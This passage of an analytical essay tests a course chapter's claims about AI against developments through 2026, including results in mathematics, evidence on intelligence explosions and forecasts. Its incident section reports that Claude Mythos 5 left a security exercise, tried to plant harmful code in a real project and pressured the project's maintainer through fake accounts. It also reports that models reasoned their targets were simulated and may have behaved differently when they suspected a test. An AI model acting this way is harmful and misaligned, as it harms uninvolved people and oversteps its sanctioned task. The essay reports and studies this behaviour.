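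By 2026 some people in the industry were saying that the singularity had already arrived. In *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*, Andreas Dengel, an executive director of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, quotes Altman as saying "We are now in the singularity" and disagrees. He argues that people still develop each generation of AI, which then helps them develop the next. He thinks the systems still lack continuous learning, a robust understanding of the world and a grasp of cause and effect. He also notes that Altman was preparing to list his company on the stock market and had good reason to make the technology sound momentous.

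Dengel is the closest of these critics to Roos, who had said in the University of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence is not smart yet* that people exaggerate the pace of AI development. Both point to the limits of existing methods and regard the choice of goals as political. But Dengel concedes that the singularity is a long-term possibility and that AI is already more intelligent than people in many respects, or soon will be. He is calm mainly because he thinks people remain the "innovation engine", but he also says that AI already writes software and supports research. So he and Altman disagree partly about how much of the work people still have to do, and that amount can shrink.

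### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

Roos, Bender, Zador and LeCun all claimed that talk of catastrophe crowds out concern about present harm. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various dangers.

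Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Participants were also much more concerned about the immediate harms to begin with. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more worry about catastrophe leaves less for immediate harms.

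People can worry about two things at once, but a foundation cannot spend the same million euros on both, and a parliamentary committee that discusses extinction all afternoon cannot use that time to discuss job applications. A survey experiment cannot measure whether the warnings shift funding or legislative time. Researchers would have to follow grants, hearings and bills over several years and estimate what would have happened without the warnings. The AI Act is one case against the claim that the warnings draw lawmakers away from present problems. European lawmakers negotiated and passed it in 2023 and 2024, when talk of extinction was most prominent, and kept its rules on hiring and credit. But the law was already in progress before the letters appeared, and a single case cannot settle the question.

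Roos told FCAI that decades of films and pictures keep people from recognising the AI around them. Hoes and Gilardi did not quite test this claim, because a few headlines in a survey cannot reproduce decades of exposure, and the participants who read about other things had grown up with the same films.

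## How the chapter's claims have fared against later AI systems

Roos made his technical arguments in 2017 and 2018, before ChatGPT was released. His first argument, that each new skill needs a different system, has held up worst against later models.

### One system, many skills

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The text includes recipes, computer programs and mathematical proofs, and a network that predicts all of them well has to learn something about how each one works. If a user types the first half of a program, the most likely continuation is a sensible second half. Developers then give the model problems whose answers they can check, and adjust its weights to make successful approaches more common. The same network can learn both code and algebra this way.

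Mathematics is a good test because people can check the results. In 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a contest for high-school students that demands written proofs several pages long. The model used no outside tools, and Scientific American described it as a general-purpose reasoning model. The programmer Simon Willison quoted OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck as calling it "a next-word prediction machine".

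AI then moved from contest problems to research. By July 2026, AI systems had made significant contributions to mathematics on their own, according to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI's guide to a set of unsolved problems for testing AI. A month later, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results in fields from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography. One model produced them all, and finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total.

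On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a single unreleased model produced them and that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. The model solved or made progress on about 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of the 372 problems were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. For 42%, there is a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release over a sign error and revised 14 others.

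Later that month Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a result about a famous puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives *n* variables, each of which is either true or false, and a list of conditions on three variables at a time, and asks whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the combinations takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra variable doubles the work. Cleverer methods reduce the number, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that no method could escape this kind of growth. It said that for some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm needs at least

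$$2^{cn}$$

steps on the hardest cases. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. An internal Claude model found the core of it on 16 October with no human input, and there is a Lean version of the proof.

One kind of system can therefore write prose, program and prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove. This refutes the claim that each skill needs its own system, at least if the claim is about AI in general. The claim was a fair description of most AI in 2018, and Roos limited it to "current methods".

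The claim that general AI will not arise by accident is harder to judge. Laboratories built the later systems on purpose but did not have to plan each skill separately. The course's picture of AI misleads most on this point, because a student who has learned that a program does one task, chosen and specified by a person, would not expect a text predictor to become good at mathematics. The first chapter's statement that researchers had practically abandoned general AI is now plainly wrong.

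These results do not show that AI can do "any intellectual task", the course's standard for general AI. Mathematics suits language models unusually well because the work consists of text and a computer can often check it. Outsiders also cannot test what else OpenAI's model can do. Constantin reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had asked laboratories to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result, but Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten.

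### Rising difficulty and runaway progress

The 3-SAT result also bears on Roos's second argument, that computers' capacity grows exponentially but their ability to solve problems does not. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a precise version of that idea for one kind of problem, and it turned out to be false. In practice this changes little. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined a similar algorithm that OpenAI released in the same month and calculated that it still amounts to trying every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. His figure does not apply to Anthropic's algorithm, which is different.

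There is good evidence for Roos's broader point that discoveries get harder to make. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists compared the growth of various technologies with the number of people working on them. The density of computer chips had kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

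That sounds like strong support for Roos until one puts it into the model with *k*, the factor by which the work grows from one doubling to the next. Chip density doubled about twenty times in the period, so

$$k \approx 18^{1/20} \approx 1.16$$

which is far below 2, the value at which self-improvement stops speeding up. If a machine's ability responded to research as chip density did, and the machine did the research, progress would accelerate. Of course, a chip twice as dense is not a researcher twice as good, and chip makers also needed ever more expensive factories. But the standard evidence that ideas are getting harder to find does not show that they get harder fast enough for Roos's conclusion.

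Estimates for software are closer to the dividing line. Economists often use a number *r*, which says how many times performance doubles when total research effort doubles once. It is related to *k* by

$$k = 2^{1/r}$$

so progress speeds up if *r* is above 1. Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software lie on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued from evidence of this kind that AI able to automate all AI research might set off an explosion even without more chips. The weak point is that researchers got more computers every year as well as more colleagues, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from ideas and how much from bigger experiments.

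Progress has been fast. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that a developer can match last year's model with about a sixth of the computing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing to the recent growth in capabilities, but he still called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for research. Neither account is enough to determine *k*, because the effort going into AI was also growing, and growing effort can keep progress fast for decades even as further progress gets harder, as it did with chips.

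Runaway progress also depends on how much of the research AI can do. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported an experiment in which AI agents at Anthropic tried to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each failure had a score, so an agent could try a method, check the score and try again.

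There is no such score for choosing what to work on. In *TASTE*, from the same month, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. As long as people have to pick the projects, their judgement limits the pace of research, however quickly the agents carry the projects out. It is unclear how long that will last. Both experiments also concern safety research, which may differ from making models more capable.

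The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which draws on extensive unpublished data from Anthropic. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of mid-July was low. It also thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for automated research. Crossing that threshold would not mean that an intelligence explosion had begun. But in 2018 Roos presented rising difficulty as a reason to set the subject aside, and by 2026 a leading laboratory had set a threshold to give early warning of it.

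### The July 2026 incident

Roos's third argument was that a machine able to escape human control would have to understand people well enough to know that they want more than paper clips. An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides some evidence on whether such understanding makes a machine safe.

In July 2026 AISI was testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. It had left internet access on and some safety filters off to find out what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, in ten of which an agent left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5.

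In the worst case, the model tried to get harmful code into an unrelated software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. It did this without being asked, while trying to complete its task. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted and that its staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

The model had described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. If this was simply a mistake, better information should have stopped the model. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Models on long tasks work from summaries of what they have done so far, so the researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer and the internet were real. They then let the model continue in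 a simulation, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet even with all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs.

The gap in Roos's argument appears here in a working system, because the model could recognise the harm when asked, but this did not guide its actions. It differs somewhat from Bostrom's paper-clip machine, which is not mistaken about what people want. Mythos 5 often produced bad reasons for believing that its target was not real. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants.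 All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which allowed the model to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which rewards finishing tasks causes it, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to find out.

They also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios to see whether the problem was peculiar to one model.

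| Model | Company | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | harmful or not allowed |
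| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | harmful or not allowed |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better, which is encouraging. The company may have fixed the problem, or the newer models may be better at noticing when they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Claude models did so far more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

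At OpenAI the rate rose, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already found before Astra's release. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because its written reasoning stated in 89% of its runs that the results were fabricated, and it might act differently if it believed they were real. GPT-5.5's rate of zero is also less reassuring than it looks, since that model held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail.

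All this happened in security exercises, where the models were assigned to break into systems, and the same models may behave better in ordinary office work. The incident was also far from catastrophic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued in August that the expected harm from its models' known misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on the company's internal report.

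The reviewers' main reason was that the models' capabilities were still too limited for catastrophic damage, whereas Roos had counted on a dangerous machine being clever enough to understand us. As AI improves, the reviewers' reason becomes weaker and Roos's becomes stronger. The July incident fits the reviewers' reason better.

### Forecasts, including Roos's own

The advice to distrust forecasts has held up best. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, when AI would outperform top professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Armstrong and Sotala found in 2012 that forecasters favoured dates 15 to 25 years ahead, and these new dates are 24 and 21 years ahead.

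People at Anthropic expect faster progress. In a survey the company published in October, 91% of the staff who responded thought AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do and differed mainly about what comes next. Anthropic's staff can see unreleased models, but people who expect AI to matter enormously are also more likely to take a job there.

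The two surveys contradict each other less than their dates suggest, because a system could make one great discovery in chemistry long before it could outperform the best lawyers, accountants and editors at their jobs. Students could have learned from the chapter's treatment of the 47% of jobs that a forecast means little unless one knows exactly what it is a forecast of.

Forecasts of slow progress deserve the same distrust. Anyone who had predicted AI's progress in mathematics from its earlier failures would have been badly wrong. Until 2025, according to Scientific American, AI systems had failed "spectacularly" at the kind of proof the Olympiad requires. Fifteen months after the contest, OpenAI was posting hundreds of research papers.

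Roos predicted that self-driving cars would be routine in Helsinki by 2028, and he thought they would probably have a lower risk of accidents than human drivers. He was right to take the technology seriously, since driverless taxis already carry paying passengers in several American cities. But self-driving cars seem unlikely to become routine within about a year and a half in Helsinki, where winters are long and snowy. Roos also used them as an example of how developers could combine separate narrow methods in one product. He was probably too optimistic about that kind of AI, and he did not foresee how far a single general method would go.
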